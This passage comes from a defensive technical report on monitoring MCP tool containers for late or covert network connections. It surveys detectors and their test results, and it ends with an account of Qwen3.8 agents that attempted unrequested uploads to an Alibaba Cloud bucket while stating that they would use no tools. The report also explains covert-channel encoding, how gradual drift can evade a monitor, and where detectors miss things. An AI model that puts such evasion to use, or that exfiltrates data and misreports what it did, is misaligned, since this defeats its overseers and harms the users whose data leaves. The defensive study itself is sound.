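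It can, however, enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless behaviour. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for commands that an agent tries to run. It first runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds back the command's network requests until it has checked them. If a program reads a sensitive file and then writes to a second file, Tether generally treats the second file as sensitive too, even if the program copied nothing. It would let the agent upload a status report before that step but block the identical upload command afterwards.

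Tether can detect and block contact with a background program it doesn't trace, but it can't follow data through that program in detail. This is a significant gap for late connections, because a program that keeps running in the background is one of their likely causes.

The underlying problem predates containers. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong answers if the program does its job badly, but there is usually no sign if it leaks the data.

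Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can hide information in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on the bill it sends the customer. Or it can use what he called a covert channel, one that nobody designed to carry information, such as its effect on the computer's speed. "Covert egress" differs because it includes ordinary connections that nobody disclosed.

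The download requests that `fetch_model` makes are legitimate, but their order could carry hidden data. Sixteen requests can be sent in about 21 trillion different orders, which is enough to encode 44 bits, or roughly five letters of text. Stealing a file of comments this way would be slow, but a short code would fit, and the destination, timing and byte count could all look normal.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such a channel. Here, a trusted downloader, rather than the tool, would choose and send the requests. He also suggested a less demanding option, accepting some leakage but limiting the amount. A cap on uploaded bytes would limit large leaks but wouldn't catch a leak of 44 bits.

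He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. In the first leak on his list, a program collects data, waits for its owner to call it, and hands the data over. An MCP server that runs all day could do something similar by keeping the comments from one task and sending them to `huggingface.co` during the next download, when the rule treats a connection there as expected. Running each task in a fresh container, with no storage carried over, would prevent this.

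### The records and what each one misses

The rule has to combine the tool call log, which records task times, with the network logs, which record destinations but not the task behind each connection.

| Record | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call log | The start and end of each task, and the tool's name | All network activity, and any work that continues after the result |
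| DNS log | The hostname behind an address | Connections that need no new lookup, and whether a connection followed a lookup |
| Proxy log | The requested hostname and port, and any refusals | Traffic that doesn't use the proxy, and the process responsible |
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, duration and bytes in each direction | The hostname, the process, and often when the bytes moved |
| Kernel events through eBPF | The time, process, container and address of each attempt | The hostname, and anything before the monitor started |

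A flow record summarises the traffic between two addresses and ports. Some systems write one only when the connection closes or at long intervals, such as every half hour. To detect data sent after the task has ended, the operator should shorten the interval to a minute or less, or have the monitor read the kernel's byte counters at the end of each grace period.

The proxy log is the easiest to read, but a tool may be able to bypass the proxy. Gopalakrishna tested this on a Kubernetes cluster where only an environment setting directed programs to a proxy. The proxy blocked a normal web request, but a program that opened its own connection reached the forbidden service. A control in the kernel blocked both attempts.

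Kernel records have gaps too. If the eBPF program starts just after the container, it can miss the first connection. Gopalakrishna's version covers only IPv4, the older form of internet address, so a machine that also uses IPv6 would need additional hooks.

### Joining the records

The logs identify the same container in different ways. The client's log has the name of an MCP server, the proxy's has a private address, and a kernel event has a process number and a control group, or cgroup, which is the kernel's label for a group of processes. To match them, an operator can work through these steps:

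1. When a container starts, save its ID, cgroup, private address and the name of the MCP server inside it. Save the start and stop times as well, because Docker can later give the same address to another container.
2. Take the start and end of each call from the client's log, and use the server's name to attach them to the container.
3. For each connection in the kernel's log, use the cgroup to find the container. Then use the process number and the process's start time to find the program, since Linux reuses process numbers.
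4. Find the hostname in the proxy log, in the opening message of the encrypted connection, or in a recent DNS reply to the same container. The DNS reply is the weakest evidence, because many sites can share an address.
5. Match the flow record by its addresses and ports, and read the byte counts.
6. Apply the rule.

A proxy complicates the fourth step. The kernel's record shows a connection to the proxy, and only the proxy's log contains the real destination. The container's address and port can link the two records, but Squid's standard log format leaves out the client's port, so the operator has to add it.

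Gopalakrishna's system uses a socket cookie, a number the kernel gives each connection endpoint, to link its own records. The number stays unique for the life of the endpoint, and a program can't choose it or copy another's. The same record holds a fingerprint of the program's file, so renaming the program doesn't disguise it.

Clocks also need checking because, although containers on one machine share its clock, the client may run on a laptop and the proxy on another server. If their clocks can differ by two seconds and requests normally take up to three seconds to finish, the grace period should be at least five seconds. A much longer grace period would hide connections that open soon after the result. Slow jobs that the client polls may need a few more seconds.

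### AgentSight: linking requests to actions

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that automatically joins two of these views. One eBPF program reads messages between the agent and its language model where the encryption library handles them as plain text. Another records kernel events, such as a program starting, a file being opened or a connection attempt.

AgentSight uses three clues to link a message to an event. It traces each process back to its parent to see whether the agent started it. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply. It also checks whether a filename, web address or command in the reply appears in the event. A second language model then checks the combined record for suspicious behaviour.

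In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a list of the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model identified these as an attack.

The monitoring slowed the tasks only slightly. With Claude Code as the agent, it added 3.4% to the time needed to study a code repository, 4.9% to a code-writing task and 0.4% to compiling a project, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only three times with the monitor and three times without. The smallest difference, about a third of a second in a 92-second job, could easily be due to chance.

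Two of the clues would probably fail for a connection that `fetch_model` makes ten minutes after the result. The model may not have replied within half a second of the connection, and the destination may not appear in any message. Tracing parent processes may not help either. When a client launches a server with `docker run`, Docker's background service starts the container, so the process inside it doesn't descend from the agent. The operator needs the container's ID to link that process to the agent.

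A connection that AgentSight can't link to any message could still be a useful warning, but the tool's developers didn't test it for that purpose. AgentSight only observes, so blocking the connection would take another system.

### ClawLess: turning a rule into enforcement

In *ClawLess*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first write policies in temporal logic, a notation for stating what may happen and when, and then enforce them in the kernel. One policy permanently bars an agent from writing to outbound connections once it has read a sensitive file. Until then, the agent can use the network normally.

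A compiler turns each policy into rules for system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. The rules must cover every relevant call, because different calls can do nearly the same thing. A program can send data with `sendto`, `sendmsg` or `sendfile`, so a rule that omitted one would leave that method unchecked. Small programs in the kernel then check each call as it begins. ClawLess also runs the agent on a user-space kernel, an extra layer that handles most of the agent's system calls so that they don't reach the machine's kernel directly.

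An operator could express the late-connection rule in the same kind of logic:

□(end → (¬connect W start))

The box means "at all times", the arrow means "implies", and W means "until, if ever". The whole line means that after each task ends, the container opens no connection until the next call starts. It leaves out the grace period and assumes that tasks don't overlap. Unlike the ban in the sensitive-file policy, this one ends, because `fetch_model` will need the network for its next download.

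ClawLess is a useful design to borrow from, but Lu and colleagues report no measurements of its overhead or accuracy, and there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

Gopalakrishna's system holds each new connection in the kernel until a separate program, the verifier, approves it. Each approval covers one connection and works once. The median hold on a test machine was 4.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a forty-second download. The verifier accepts any policy, so it could apply the late-connection rule if the client reported when tasks start and end. Gopalakrishna didn't test this combination.

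### Eight events from one container

The log below shows how the rule would classify invented traffic from `fetch_model`. The manifest declares only `huggingface.co`, the grace period is five seconds, and the operator records connections without blocking them. The first call starts at 14:00:00 and returns its result at 14:00:40. A second call starts at 14:30:00.

| | Time | Event | Classification |
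|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:01 | A connection to `huggingface.co` opens | Expected |
| 2 | 14:00:03 | A connection to a storage host opens | Undeclared, during the task |
| 3 | 14:00:43 | A connection to `huggingface.co` opens | Expected, within the grace period |
| 4 | 14:04:10 | The connection from event 1 sends another 40 KB | Late data to a declared host |
| 5 | 14:10:40 | A connection to `huggingface.co` opens | Late, declared |
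| 6 | 14:12:05 | The container looks up an unfamiliar hostname, but no connection follows | Outside the rule |
| 7 | 14:15:00 | A connection to the unfamiliar host opens | Late, undeclared |
| 8 | 14:30:02 | A connection to `huggingface.co` opens | Expected, second task |

An allowlist built from the manifest would have blocked events 2 and 7 and permitted events 4 and 5. Blocking event 2 would have broken the download, and the right response is to correct the manifest. A rule based only on when connections open would have caught event 5 but missed event 4.

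Events 4 and 7 deserve attention first. A check for a newer version of a file should need only a few kilobytes of outgoing data, and 40 KB could hold several hundred short customer comments. Event 5 might be such a check, and its byte count would help show whether it was.

Event 6 is a DNS lookup, not a connection, but the operator should keep the record because it shows that the container had the hostname three minutes before it connected. A lookup can also carry a little data, so a strict operator might apply the same time limit to DNS.

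Event 8 is the least certain of the "expected" results. The second call probably caused it, but a timer left over from the first call could have opened the same connection at the same moment. The rule gives the same result in both cases. Using a new container for the second call would have ended any such timer.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Even a good detector can overwhelm an operator with false alarms if real cases are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that this makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for a detection system in practice.

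Take a company whose tools finish 10,000 tasks a day, and suppose that covert egress follows five of them. These numbers are only for illustration. A detector that catches 95% of the real cases raises 4.75 true alerts a day on average. If it also raises a false alarm after 1% of the other 9,995 tasks, that adds about 100 false alerts. The share of alerts that are true is

4.75 / (4.75 + 99.95) ≈ 4.5%.

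A lower false alarm rate changes the picture:

| False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 4.75 | 1 | 83% |

Catching more real cases would barely help. If the detector caught every one but still had a 1% false alarm rate, the share of true alerts would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing the false ones would still take almost 17 hours a day.

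It also takes a lot of data to show that a detector is this accurate. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run about 30,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm. At this company, that is three days of normal work, but most published test sets are much smaller.

False alarms from real tools also tend to come in groups. One popular library with a telemetry heartbeat could account for most of the 100. If the monitor raised an alert for every message instead of every task, a single container sending a message every ten minutes could produce 144 alerts a day. Turning off the telemetry would remove all of these. Muting every alert about a familiar host is riskier, because an operator who muted `huggingface.co` would never see events 4 and 5.

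### Taking away network access at the task end

The operator can make detection much easier by withdrawing the container's network access when the grace period ends. Any later connection attempt is then a violation, so the monitor can flag it without checking whether the destination or upload size looks normal. If the block also covers connections already open, the attempts send no data out. Harmless attempts will still raise alerts, but the operator can trace each cause once and disable it.

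This delays the next call's download until the container has its access back, and it breaks any tool that streams a dataset after returning its result. Neither should be much of a problem for `fetch_model`, which has everything on disk by the time the task ends.

Researchers have used the same idea to block system calls that servers no longer need after start-up. A server may need to start other programs or change its own permissions during start-up, but then spend months only answering requests. If the system calls for those tasks aren't blocked, an attacker who takes over the server can still use them.

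Lei, Sun and colleagues' project page *Container Security* describes SPEAKER, a 2017 system that gives a container one list of permitted system calls while it boots and a shorter one while it runs. SPEAKER removed more than 50% of the system calls available to running database containers and more than 35% of those available to running web servers. The page also describes a version that adds a third list for shutdown, which removed more than 68% across eight containers.

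SPEAKER builds its lists by watching what a container does, so a rare but legitimate call may be missing. *Hybrid System Call Profiling Approach for Container Protection* (Xing et al., 2023) adds a second list based on static analysis. When a container makes a call that isn't on the observed list, the system checks it against the second one.

Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction*, analyzed the code of six widely used servers, including Nginx and Redis. Of 17 system calls that attackers often use, counted separately for each server, they eliminated 35 by removing those a server never needs. Also removing those it needs only at start-up raised the total to 53. In four of the servers, the method blocked `execve`, which could stop a compromised server from launching another program to make connections later.

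The method couldn't remove `socket` or `connect`, the calls that open a connection, from any of the six servers. The researchers explain that such servers may need to contact a database or another service at any time. The results support the general idea of withdrawing privileges, but they don't show that doing so stops late connections.

`fetch_model` is a better candidate because it has no reason to connect between calls. But its phases repeat, and a process normally can't remove a system-call filter. SPEAKER avoids this by changing Linux so that the filter can be updated. An operator who uses a new container for each download doesn't need that change, because access never has to be restored in the old container. Blocking `connect` would also leave existing connections usable, so for most operators a rule on the container's network is simpler than a system-call filter.

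The withdrawal must happen at a clearly defined point. Ghavamnia and colleagues had an expert mark where start-up ends in each server's code. Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues (2023) later built SysPart, which finds that point automatically, even without the source code. With an MCP tool, the client already receives a result when the task ends and could use it to signal the firewall.

### What to save before stopping the container

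An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May, but that the company took no action until early July.

The obvious response is to stop the container, but this destroys evidence. The processes end, their memory disappears, and the kernel deletes the container's private network. If the client launched the container with Docker's `--rm` option, Docker also deletes any files stored only inside it. A safer order is:

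1. Pause the container, which freezes its processes so that they can't delete files or write more data. Then block its traffic from outside, because the kernel may still send data that a process handed over before the pause.
2. Save what exists only while the container does: its memory, its processes and their parents, its open connections with their byte counts, and its entries in the kernel's connection table.
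3. Save the files that changed, the exact image, the launch options and the contents of any shared folders.
4. Copy the tool call, DNS, proxy, flow and kernel logs from the moment the container started, since an earlier call may have launched the process responsible. Note how far apart the clocks are.
5. Save the manifest and the network rule that was actually in force, along with the software versions.
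6. Stop the container, and make sure the client doesn't start a new copy.

If a large upload is under way, the operator should block the traffic first and accept that the program may react.

The container's memory is worth the effort of copying because it may hold the keys to the encrypted connections. If the operator also recorded the packets, those keys might reveal what the container sent. The memory may also contain the customer comments and any access tokens the tool used, so the copy needs as much protection as the originals. The operator should also cancel those tokens, because anyone who has already copied them can use them from another machine after the container is gone.

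## How well detectors have done in controlled tests

An operator choosing a monitor needs to know how many harmful connections it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Logs from ordinary use are rarely enough to measure either, because nobody knows for certain which connections were harmful. In a controlled test, researchers alter some of the tools, so they know for every run whether the monitor should raise an alarm.

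### ShieldNet: recognising altered tools by their traffic

In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the traffic of tools from 139 real MCP servers with and without a hidden change. An altered tool still does its job and returns its usual result, but it also runs a script that might search the local network, send data out or contact a machine standing in for an attacker's. The scripts cover 29 such activities. Combining them with the tools gave 24,756 altered cases, compared with 1,224 unaltered ones. The study first appeared in April, and these figures come from the December revision.

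A coding agent inserted the scripts. A second agent then received an ordinary request, written by a language model, that required the tool. At first, each script sent a recognisable signal to confirm that it had run. The researchers removed this signal before recording the test traffic, so no detector could rely on it. They also randomly chose the addresses each script contacted, from a range that overlapped with addresses the unaltered tools contact.

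One altered tool correctly reported the time in India while it sent dozens of requests to a device on the test network. GPT-4.1 received the record of this traffic and still judged the run harmless, because the user had only asked for the time.

ShieldNet captures every packet and also routes web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. It combines both records into a list of events in time order, such as DNS lookups and web requests. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters then reads the list and labels the run as harmless or as one of the known attacks. Yuan and colleagues trained this model on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109. They compared it with twelve other detectors, including these:

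| Detector | What it examines | Altered tools caught | Unaltered tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | Decrypted traffic | Over 99% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Decrypted traffic | About 83% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Decrypted traffic | About 81% | 28.4% |
| Suricata, a standard intrusion detector | Traffic | About 3% | 0% |
| Safe-NID, a learned intrusion detector | Traffic | 100% | 100% |
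| GPT-5.2 | The tool's inputs and outputs | About 1% | 1.2% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | The tool's description | About 1% | 0.9% |

The shares caught are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of altered tools caught and the share of unaltered tools cleared. The last two detectors had little chance of doing better because the researchers deliberately left descriptions and results unchanged. Their scores are therefore not evidence against reading a tool's code as a way to detect alterations.

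ShieldNet's main result is an F1 score of 0.995 on single runs. F1 combines the share of altered runs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It is misleadingly high here because about 95% of the test cases are altered. Safe-NID scored 0.974 by flagging every case.

Ordinary network intrusion detection tools may have trouble telling agent traffic from malicious traffic. The tools that Sohail (2026) tested in *When Agents Look Like Beacons* flagged neither kind, though the simulated malicious runs were too short for one of the tools to score.

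The false alarm rate is more useful than F1 to someone running a monitor. ShieldNet's was 0.8% for single runs. At that rate, the company imagined earlier, with 10,000 tasks a day, would still get about 80 false alerts a day.

### How ShieldNet did on unfamiliar tools

None of the 109 test servers appeared in training, and some belonged to one of 17 categories, such as search and translation, that the researchers had also held back. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 2.6% of unaltered tools in those categories, compared with 2.0% in the categories used for training. It also detected three hidden activities that were absent from its training, with F1 scores from 0.949 to 0.982. Yuan and colleagues think it had learned what harmless agent traffic looks like, so unexplained traffic stood out.

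ShieldNet had not been trained on these tools, but it had been trained in the same test environment. The environment matters because containers on the same network routinely request each other's hardware addresses, which led the general-purpose models to label 23–28% of the unaltered tools as network scanners. ShieldNet had been trained on this background traffic, but a company with a different network might have to retrain it.

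ShieldNet's 22 false alarms mostly involved tools that exchange data with outside web services, such as social media sites and market data feeds. `fetch_model` produces similar traffic, since each download opens a burst of connections to several hosts. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving the detector a list of the services each server should contact, which an accurate manifest would provide.

ShieldNet also depends heavily on decryption. Without it, ShieldNet flagged 89.7% of unaltered tools, up from 2.3%, because the agent's normal calls to its language model looked just like an encrypted upload. A model trained from the start on encrypted traffic might do better, but an operator who can't decrypt shouldn't expect the published accuracy.

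The main limitation for this report is that the results don't show how well ShieldNet would detect a connection made after a task has ended. The hidden scripts run immediately on every call, and Yuan and colleagues leave conditional, delayed and slow attacks to future work.

ShieldNet can run continuously, which is necessary for catching a connection made after the task has ended. In this mode, it examines the latest 100 events each time 50 new ones arrive. In a separate test, it caught 99.4% of altered runs and flagged 2.9% of harmless ones, with an average delay of 5.8 seconds after the attack finished. But on a quiet machine, a single late connection might produce far fewer than 50 events, so the check could come much later.

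### AegisMCP: flagging new destinations

*AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that works without decryption. It is designed for smart homes where an agent controls locks, lights and cameras through MCP.

AegisMCP represents activity as a graph whose points are agents, servers, tools, devices and outside hosts. A line between two points records an event, such as an agent calling a tool or a tool contacting a host. Each connection has a time, a destination, a port and a byte count.

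Every ten seconds, AegisMCP builds a graph from the latest events and scores the new lines. The score is a weighted sum of several signals. A neural network, trained first on harmless activity, judges how unusual the line looks. Other signals reflect the number and order of tool calls in the session, the size of the transfer and whether the link is new. If t̂ is the last time a link of this kind appeared and Δ is a set period, the novelty signal is

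1 if t − t̂ > Δ, and 0 otherwise.

AegisMCP also treats a destination it hasn't seen before as a warning sign. In the earlier log of eight events, this would help detect the connection to an unfamiliar host at 14:15, but not the late connection to `huggingface.co` at 14:10, because the container had contacted that host a few minutes before.

AegisMCP's detector is fast enough for a cheap home computer. On a mini-PC without a graphics card, the model processed 95% of the ten-second windows of events in 0.69 milliseconds or less each. Alerts take longer because AegisMCP waits for the window to end, then two more seconds for late events.

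With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 2% of harmless sessions, AegisMCP caught 55.7% of attack sessions. A detector that used only traffic statistics caught 12.7%, and one that followed the order of tool calls caught 22.8%.

The test of AegisMCP was probably small. All the published detection rates are consistent with a set of 79 attack sessions, of which AegisMCP caught 44, and its hourly false alarm rate is consistent with two false alarms in about 28 hours. If there were 79 sessions, AegisMCP's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 66%.

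The gap between AegisMCP and the traffic-only detector may also be smaller than it looks. The traffic-only detector raised no false alarms, so its threshold may have been stricter than necessary. The chance that a detector scores a random attack session above a random harmless one doesn't depend on the threshold, and it was 98.5% for AegisMCP and 97.5% for the traffic-only detector.

The scenarios only loosely resemble real use. Scripts generated a day or two of household activity, and about one session in ten was an attack, a far higher share than a real home would see. The home had 19 simulated devices and one real camera with a siren. The main accuracy test included only two families of attack.

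A bigger problem is that the researchers used simple rules to label sessions as attacks, with only spot checks of the results. One rule matched sessions in which the agent called tools from a newly installed server. AegisMCP gives extra weight to much the same pattern, so the test partly measures whether the detector agrees with the rules. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are heuristic.

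AegisMCP links some connections to a session by their timing, so a connection that opens ten minutes after the result could be linked to the wrong session or to none. The researchers also exclude long-term covert channels and say that attackers could spread their steps across several windows to avoid detection.

### Evidence from the kernel

Some detectors use system calls instead of network traffic. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which checks downloaded models for hidden code. ModelShield is relevant to `fetch_model` because a harmful model can stay inactive until another tool loads it.

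ModelShield loads each model, runs it on made-up input and uses eBPF to record what happens. When loading starts, it stores a label in the kernel for the thread that loads the model, and each new thread or child process inherits the label. The label lets ModelShield distinguish the model's connections from those of the surrounding software, even when the model opens them through another program.

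Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models from three public sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of them gave an outsider control of the user's machine and had 108 downloads after three days online. Four static scanners caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. That comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that it detected. On a separate dataset assembled by other researchers, ModelShield raised no false alarms and missed only models whose hidden code did nothing harmful during the scan.

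Half of the scans finished within 12.3 seconds and 90% within 35.5 seconds. That is fast enough to be practical for a site with thousands of uploads a day, but a scan this short would miss code that waits ten minutes before acting.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared ten detectors on 4,047 recorded sessions. In each session, an agent worked in a new container while a monitor logged the system calls. Some sessions used altered MCP servers, and others exposed the agent to harmful instructions in files, web pages or the user's own request. The harmless sessions included similar work. On the most useful measurements, the typical harmless session closely matched the typical harmful one, and only the extreme values separated the two groups.

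The researchers gave the detectors 57 measurements from the system calls, 29 from the agent's messages and tool descriptions, or all 86 together. System calls were informative on their own, but the detectors generally did best with both sources, because each revealed attacks that the other missed. Operators who already keep both kinds of log therefore have good reason to combine them.

This test is poorly suited to late connections, even though a session runs from the container's start to its shutdown. Many of the measurements are session totals, such as the number of connection attempts, which include connections opened before and after the result without distinguishing them.

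The scoring could also miss a late connection. A session counts as harmful only if the monitor recorded the attack's effect. If an altered tool waited ten minutes to connect and the container stopped first, the session would count as harmless or drop out of the scoring. King and colleagues tried counting sessions as harmful when the altered part ran without the expected effect. This changed the detectors' ranking scores by at most 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, so those sessions may contain other signs of the attack. They leave to future work agents that were already running when the monitor started.

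### Servers that behave well at first

Two other tests do involve a delay, but they measure it in tool calls. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, built servers that return honest results until a chosen call and false ones from then on. If the switch comes at call N and the honest result of call t is rₜ, the agent receives

rₜ when t < N, and an altered version of rₜ when t ≥ N.

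Researchers created 360 tasks in four areas and allowed six language models up to 15 tool calls per task. The attack succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the agent received an altered result.

The SHIELD defence learns what normal results look like from the honest calls. It then checks later results for missing fields, unusual numbers or an unexpected number of records, and blocks those that differ too much. It can also use a language model to judge whether a result is plausible, although the main figures come from the simpler checks.

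SHIELD reduced the attack success rate to 42.7%. It worked well for financial data, cutting the rate from 73.8% to 28.9%, but barely helped with code repositories, where the rate fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Repository results are large and varied, which makes it harder to learn what is normal. Model downloads vary just as much, from a few kilobytes to many gigabytes, so a monitor that learned normal traffic for `fetch_model` could have the same difficulty.

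SHIELD raised false alarms on an average of 7.7% of honest calls, a rate Rostamzadeh and colleagues call low. If false alarms occurred independently, a task with ten honest calls would still have a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.923¹⁰ ≈ 0.55).

SHIELD examines tool results and ignores network traffic. It probably wouldn't have caught `postmark-mcp`, whose results looked normal.

In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that looks at connections. It makes mock calls to a server before the agent uses it, restricts and records each real call in a sandbox, and periodically looks for changes across calls. During a call, a language model lists the domains the tool needs, which could supply the task-specific list of destinations that manifests lack.

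In the delayed attack, the server began with benign tools and switched to malicious ones at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. The researchers ran 16 trials of up to 15 calls each. MCPShield used the first five calls as its baseline and then checked for changes every three calls. A language model scored the change from 1 to 5, using signs such as new domains and connections to new addresses, and MCPShield set the threshold for rejecting the server at 4.

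MCPShield stopped between 79% and 98% of attacks, depending on which language model did the checking. Without it, the agents stopped none. Averaged over the six models, the mock calls caught about 25% of the attacks, the sandbox caught 47%, and the periodic check, which compares later calls with earlier ones, caught 18%. Most of the success therefore came from watching individual calls.

It is odd that the mock calls caught so many, because the servers were supposed to behave honestly at that stage. The mock calls may have counted towards the switch, in which case some servers would have turned malicious during the first check.

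The schedule also leaves gaps. If the periodic checks followed calls 8, 11 and 14, a server that switched at call 5 would have affected the baseline, and one that switched at call 15 would have done so after the last check.

The false alarm rate on harmless servers averaged 2.4% with GPT-4o mini and 29.4% with Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek V3.2 stopped more delayed attacks than any other model but wrongly rejected 18.8% of harmless servers. Most of the published percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so the harmless set probably had only 17 servers. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the published tests of MCPShield and two similar defences also lack multi-step attacks.

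### Does early good behaviour help the monitor?

A server that behaves well during its first calls can pass a review before it does any harm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that this delay also helps a monitor that keeps running, because the early calls provide a clean record of normal behaviour that makes the later change easier to see. A server that misbehaves from the first call may corrupt that record, because the monitor could learn the bad behaviour as normal.

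They also raise the main objection to their argument, that a patient attacker can change the behaviour so gradually that no single step crosses the threshold. How well this attack works depends on what the monitor compares each call with.

Suppose `fetch_model` normally sends 20 KB of requests during a download, and a monitor raises an alert when that amount doubles. An attacker makes the tool send 10% more each time. If the monitor compares each download with the previous one, it never raises an alert, even though the 25th increase brings the amount sent per download to almost 11 times the original. If it compares each download with the first few, it raises an alert at the eighth increase, because 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14.

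A fixed baseline limits how far behaviour can change without triggering an alert, but it goes out of date. Hugging Face's storage hosts change over time, so a monitor that never updated its list of hosts would eventually flag ordinary downloads. One compromise is to update the baseline only after someone has reviewed the change, though this gives the operator more work.

The evidence on gradual change is limited. In TrustShiftProbe's cases, SHIELD reduced the attack success rate from 77.1% to 40.5%, so slow change doesn't always defeat it. The researchers haven't yet varied how fast the change happens or when the attack begins, but propose doing so next.

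A baseline can also miss late traffic. If `fetch_model` makes a connection ten minutes after every download, starting with the first, that connection becomes part of the baseline. A monitor that looks only for changes will accept it, but the rule with a time limit would still flag it.

### What none of the tests measured

All of these researchers knew which cases they had altered or labelled as attacks, except in the large scan of public models. Most also used short runs and far more attacks than an operator would normally see. None reports how often a detector catches a connection made after the result has been returned.

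| Detector or test | When the harmful behaviour occurs | What the detector examines |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | During every call | The traffic of one call, or the latest 100 events |
| AegisMCP | During scripted sessions of tool calls | Ten-second windows, with a summary of each session |
| ModelShield | While a model loads or runs | One scan, usually under 36 seconds |
| King and colleagues' comparison | At any point before the container stops | The whole session, mostly as totals |
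| SHIELD | In the results of later calls | One result at a time, against earlier ones |
| MCPShield | From a later call onwards | Mock calls, each real call, and changes across calls |

The two tests with delayed attacks come closest to testing for late connections, but in both the server misbehaves while it answers a later call, so the monitor has a result or a sandbox record to examine. A late connection can open when no call is running, and a defence that starts working only when the next call arrives might not notice it.

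### A test for late connections

The missing test would run the same tool with the same hidden connection and change only the delay. Any drop in detection would then be due to timing. It could go like this:

1. Choose 50 real tools that download files or use outside services. Alter a copy of each so that it sends a harmless marker to a server that the tester controls. The copies should print nothing about the connection, since SandScope missed the two test programs that connected silently.
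2. Make the connection at one of five times: during the call, or 10 seconds, 1 minute, 10 minutes or 1 hour after the result.
3. At each time, try a declared and an undeclared destination. For each destination, try both a new connection and late data on an old one. With 50 tools, this gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 1,000 runs.
4. Run the unaltered tools for the same length of time, with their usual update checks, telemetry and streamed datasets switched on.
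5. Keep the client connected and the container running for two hours after every result, with no further calls.
6. Record the true time of each connection at the receiving server, and use labels like ModelShield's to confirm which call caused it. Hide both records from the detectors.

The altered runs would take 2,000 container-hours, or 20 hours with 100 containers running at once. As in ShieldNet's test, the destinations should vary and overlap with hosts that harmless tools use. Otherwise, a detector could score well by learning the tester's address.

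The results should show the detection rate for each delay separately, because an average over all five could look good even if a detector missed every connection after the first minute. If a detector caught all 50 tools in one combination of delay, destination and connection type, the tester could be 95% confident that the detector's true rate for similar tools was at least 94%.

Tests need to report false alarms per container-hour as well as per task, because a container that runs all day has more time to produce harmless late traffic. It would also help to report how long each alert took, how much data left the container before the alert, and whether the detector identified the right call.

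An allowlist and the rule with a time limit should give predictable results, because neither depends on telling harmful connections from harmless ones. It is unclear whether a trained detector like ShieldNet could separate the hidden connections from the harmless late ones, or whether it would work as well an hour later as during the call.

A harder version of the test would start a second, legitimate download just before the hidden connection opens. The time-limit rule would then accept the hidden connection if it went to a declared host, just as it accepted event 8 in the earlier log. Only a detector that traces the connection back to the first call could catch it.

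## Unrequested connections by Qwen3.8 models

In most of those tests, researchers planted the harmful connection themselves. In autumn 2026, developers found widely used models trying to contact hosts that nobody had planted or asked for. The models belong to Qwen3.8, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Many companies choose open-weight models for security because, as Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes, they reason that data can't leave if the model runs on their own servers. That is true only if the model can't act. A language model produces text and can't open a connection itself, but when it works as an agent, the software around it runs some of that text as commands, so a model file with no hidden code can still cause an upload. Someone who uses the model only for chat,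 without a shell or a network, has no immediate problem, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

From mid-September, people who ran Qwen3.8 models as agents noticed requests to an Alibaba Cloud host that did not appear anywhere in their tasks. Some compared cases in a thread on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves.

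On October 26, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported an attempted upload during its tests of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August. The tests used a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents typical security analysis tasks. The model had to write a rule for detecting when someone downloads a malicious script with `curl`, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it.

Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that the model first listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its DNS settings. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket (a named container for files) in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked. The attempt failed because the sandbox had no route to the outside.

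Just before this, the model had written that it would use no tools. It wrote this in its reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers or acts. According to Cornelißen, who cites The Register, the reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place.

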